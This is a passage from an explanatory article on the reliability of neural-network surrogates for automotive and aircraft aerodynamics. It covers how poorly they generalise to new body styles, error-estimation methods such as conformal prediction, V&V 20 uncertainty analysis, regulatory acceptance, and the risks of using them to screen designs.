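| X-MeshGraphNet | 27.8% | 111.0% | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| GINO | 26.8% | 58.2% | 23.9% | 22.1% |

Without further training, none of the networks made useful predictions for the SUVs, and one did worse than predicting zero everywhere. The most accurate network on saloon cars had the second-largest error on SUVs, so accuracy on familiar shapes did not predict accuracy on new ones. Training on ten SUV simulations removed most of the added error, but a network not trained on saloon cars did about as well with the same ten. Across all four datasets, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40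 comparisons of pressure or friction.

The two datasets differ in more than vehicle shape. Luminary simulated quarter-scale vehicles at 50 metres per second with its own solver, whereas the DrivAerML saloon cars are full-size and were simulated at 39 metres per second in OpenFOAM. Nerrise and colleagues measured how far each new vehicle was from the nearest training car and found that this distance did not determine whether pretraining would help. The SUVs were closer to the training cars than two sets of simplified, box-like bodies, yet fine-tuning beat training from scratch as rarely on the SUVs as on one of those sets.

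More accurate fields did not always produce more accurate forces, either. Fine-tuning DoMINO on the SUVs gave lower errors in pressure and friction than training from scratch, but nearly three times the error in drag. The tuned networks also became much less accurate on the vehicles they were first trained on. Transolver's error on saloon cars rose from 4.2 to 41.4 percent after fine-tuning on the ten SUVs. When the team mixed in old cases and used only those updates that also suited the new vehicles, the error rose to only 8.0 percent, which is encouraging for Luminary's continual models.

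These results help explain why published accuracy figures look so good. If engineers vary ten dimensions of one car and pick the test cases at random, nearly every test car closely resembles one in the training set. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026) criticizes Luminary's SUV data and another public dataset, DrivAerNet++, on these grounds and argues that such tests do not match industrial use. PhysicsX is a competitor, but the figures from Nerrise and colleagues support its criticism. A stricter test leaves a whole body style out of the training set. *CarBench* (2025) allows this with 8,150 simulations in three body styles, but they all use consistent solver settings, so it cannot show how accuracy is affected when the solver changes as well.

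### Can a surrogate warn of its own errors?

A surrogate would be much safer if it returned an error estimate with each prediction. One method, also used in active learning, is to compare the predictions of several copies of the network and treat disagreement as a warning, but this fails when all the copies have learned the same mistake.

Another method, called conformal prediction, uses the errors on solved designs kept out of training. An engineer sets aside 99 of these designs, compares each prediction with the solver's result, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 3 percent, a new design of the same kind has at least a 95 percent chance of an error no larger than 3 percent. The method assumes nothing about how the network works or how the errors are distributed, but the new design must come from the same population as the 99. An engineer who calibrated on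 saloon cars and then applied the 3 percent to Luminary's SUVs would be badly misled.

A program can also measure how far a new shape lies from the training shapes before making any prediction. Nerrise and colleagues use the Chamfer distance. To compute it, the program measures the distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other, then averages these distances in both directions. The check needs no solver run and would flag an SUV submitted to a model trained on saloon cars. Because it compares only shapes, the program also has to check whether operating conditions such as speed are close to those in the training data.

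For suitable problems, some older methods, such as the reduced-basis method, give a guaranteed upper limit on the error of each answer. The reduced-basis method combines a small number of stored solver results, using the governing equations to work out the proportions. Huang and colleagues recommend it where a few parameters affect the equations in a simple way. Their seepage problem did not meet that condition, and the method could not provide an answer with little computation or guarantee a limit on its error. The shapes of cars and aircraft rarely affect the equations in a simple way either, which is one reason companies turn to neural networks.

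### Verification, validation and approval

Engineers have well-established methods for verifying and validating a solver. They verify it by refining the mesh and by running problems with known solutions. *Extreme Scale Automotive Aerodynamic Simulations* (Larsson, Grover and colleagues, 2026) validates its simulations against experiments on a standard research car, with and without deflectors in front of the wheels. Testing both versions shows whether the solver predicts the effect of a change, which matters more to a designer than the drag of either car. Luminary Cloud has advertised accuracy within 1 percent for its solver at two public workshops, one on aircraft and one on cars, but that figure does not measure a surrogate's error.

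A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, V&V 20, shows how to read such a comparison. It takes the difference $E$ between simulation and measurement and sets it against the combined uncertainty of everything except the physical model:

$$u=\sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_{\text{data}}^2}$$

The three terms are the numerical error of the solver, the uncertainty in its inputs, and the uncertainty of the measurement. If a solver predicts 300 newtons of drag, a wind tunnel measures 310, and the three terms are 4, 3 and 5 newtons, then $E$ is −10 and $u$ is about 7. The physical model, perhaps its treatment of turbulence, therefore probably makes the drag 3 to 17 newtons too low. A surrogate of this solver adds a fourth term. If that term is 6 newtons, $u$ grows to about 9, and the same comparison can hardly distinguish a faulty turbulence model from chance. Engineers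 therefore have to test a surrogate against the solver to see how well it reproduces the solver's results, and also against measurements to see whether its predictions are correct.

When an agent runs the solver, its choices need testing too. A validation covers a solver used in a certain way, such as with a certain kind of mesh and turbulence model. If the agent picks another turbulence model because the usual one won't converge, the earlier comparison with the wind tunnel no longer applies, even though the software is the same. Engineers can verify an agent's study by checking its settings against the request, but to validate the agent they need to run it several times on each of a set of cases whose results are known from measurement.

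Regulators expect calculations to be backed by tests. American rules for large aircraft let a manufacturer prove the strength of a structure by analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer has to test it. The rules also accept analysis of how a seat behaves in an emergency landing, if the analysis is based on dynamic tests of a similar seat. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency checks them by buying cars and crashing some of them.

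The European procedure for measuring fuel consumption goes further, letting carmakers use simulation to calculate how much an optional part, such as a spoiler, changes the drag. The carmaker must first show that the method predicts the change in drag area (the drag coefficient times the frontal area) to within 0.015 square metres, which is 2 percent of the total drag area for the car in the earlier drag table. A surrogate might meet such a limit for familiar parts, but it is unclear whether any approval body has accepted a prediction from one.

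A summary by Distill Intelligence repeats Luminary's claim that SHIFT-Crash is "dramatically accelerating crashworthiness certification". The model may well help a carmaker bring a better design to the crash test and fail it less often, but it doesn't replace the test.

### When surrogates only screen designs

Companies that sell surrogates reply that nobody builds a product on a prediction alone, which is a good answer to much of this criticism. Engineers use the surrogate to narrow thousands of designs to a few, then confirm those with a solver or a physical test. Costa describes Blue Origin, the rocket company, working this way, and Alonso says his models complement simulation. Turner finds such models most helpful in the early, open-ended part of design.

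The answer holds if the solver is accurate enough to separate the finalists and if the screening keeps the good designs. Suppose engineers send every car with a predicted drag below 300 newtons to the solver, and the predictions have a standard error of 6 newtons. The screening then rejects a car with a true drag of 291 newtons about 7 percent of the time, which most teams could accept. But if the car has an unusual rear end, for which the surrogate predicts 20 newtons too much, the screening rejects it 97 percent of the time. Confirming the finalists won't reveal this error, because the solver only runs on designs that passed the screening. A team can check for such errors by also running the solver on a random sample of the rejected designs and on the ones least like the training data.

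In other uses, the model's predictions would not be confirmed later. Alonso suggested to Tegler that an engineer developing flight control laws, the rules by which an aircraft's computers move its control surfaces, could use a laptop to get all the aerodynamic loads from a SHIFT model. The AIAA notice also lists real-time control of physical systems as a use. A control system relies on loads at thousands of combinations of speed, angle and control position, and nobody will run a solver for each one. Engineers would have to check a sample of predictions across the whole range of flight, with most of the checks near stall, where even the simulations used to train the model are least reliable.
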